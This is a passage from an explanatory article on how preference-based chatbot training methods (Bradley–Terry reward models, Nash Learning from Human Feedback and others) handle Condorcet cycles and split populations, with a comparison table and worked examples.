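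Despite their name, the directions mainly describe how responses differ from one another, and the user's examples supply the preferences. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses their difference, but PCA treats a difference and its reverse alike, apart from an initial step that subtracts the average. Luo and colleagues derive a link between PCA and reward training, but the derivation needs a constant to be positive, and that constant equals −1/4, so the evidence for the method has to come from its test results.

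### Training towards a Nash equilibrium

A developer can also skip the scores and train the chatbot directly on predicted preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats training as a game between two chatbots, where each is trained to give answers that people would prefer to the other's. The developer looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither chatbot can do better by changing how it answers, so no alternative beats either one more than half the time.

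If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is to give that response every time. In a three-way cycle, it is a random mixture of the three responses. If A beats B by a margin of a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c, the probabilities of A, B and C are b, c and a, each divided by a + b + c. When the margins are equal, as in Condorcet's cycle, each response has a probability of one third. If B beats C by 0.6 and the other two margins are 0.2, A gets 60%, because C, the only response that beats A, usually loses to B.

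With three equal camps in Condorcet's cycle and equally many labels on each pair, the reward model in ordinary RLHF gives A, B and C equal scores. Training on these scores doesn't favor any of the responses, so the chatbot keeps giving them in the same proportions as before. This contradicts the account in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), according to which the reward model ranks A above B and B above C, and the trained chatbot always answers A.

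The methods compare as follows on the two populations:

| Method | 60% ABC, 40% BCA | Equal camps ABC, BCA and CAB |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | B first | all tied |
| Majority labels | A first | all tied |
| Cycle removal | A first | one of the three rankings, chosen arbitrarily |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, if its vectors average to zero | B has the highest score, but A is predicted to beat B | scores tied, cycle in the predictions |
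| Decomposed Reward Models, if they fit each user | A for the larger group, B for the smaller | each camp's own favorite |
| Nash training | always A | each response a third of the time |

Nash training also has a guarantee about average reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a setting where everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and choices follow a logistic curve of steepness η. In the worst case, the best possible average reward exceeds what an ordinary reward model achieves by a factor that grows at least as fast as η and at most as fast as η². For Nash training, the worst-case factor grows like η/2, which is the best that any method can guarantee from one anonymous comparison per person. The methods may be much closer on ordinary data.

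*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that always choosing the response with the highest Borda score hides a lack of consensus when there is no Condorcet winner. Nash training avoids this in a cycle but not in the 60/40 population, where it always gives A, which 40% of people rank last. Ordinary RLHF favors B in that population, which everyone ranks first or second.
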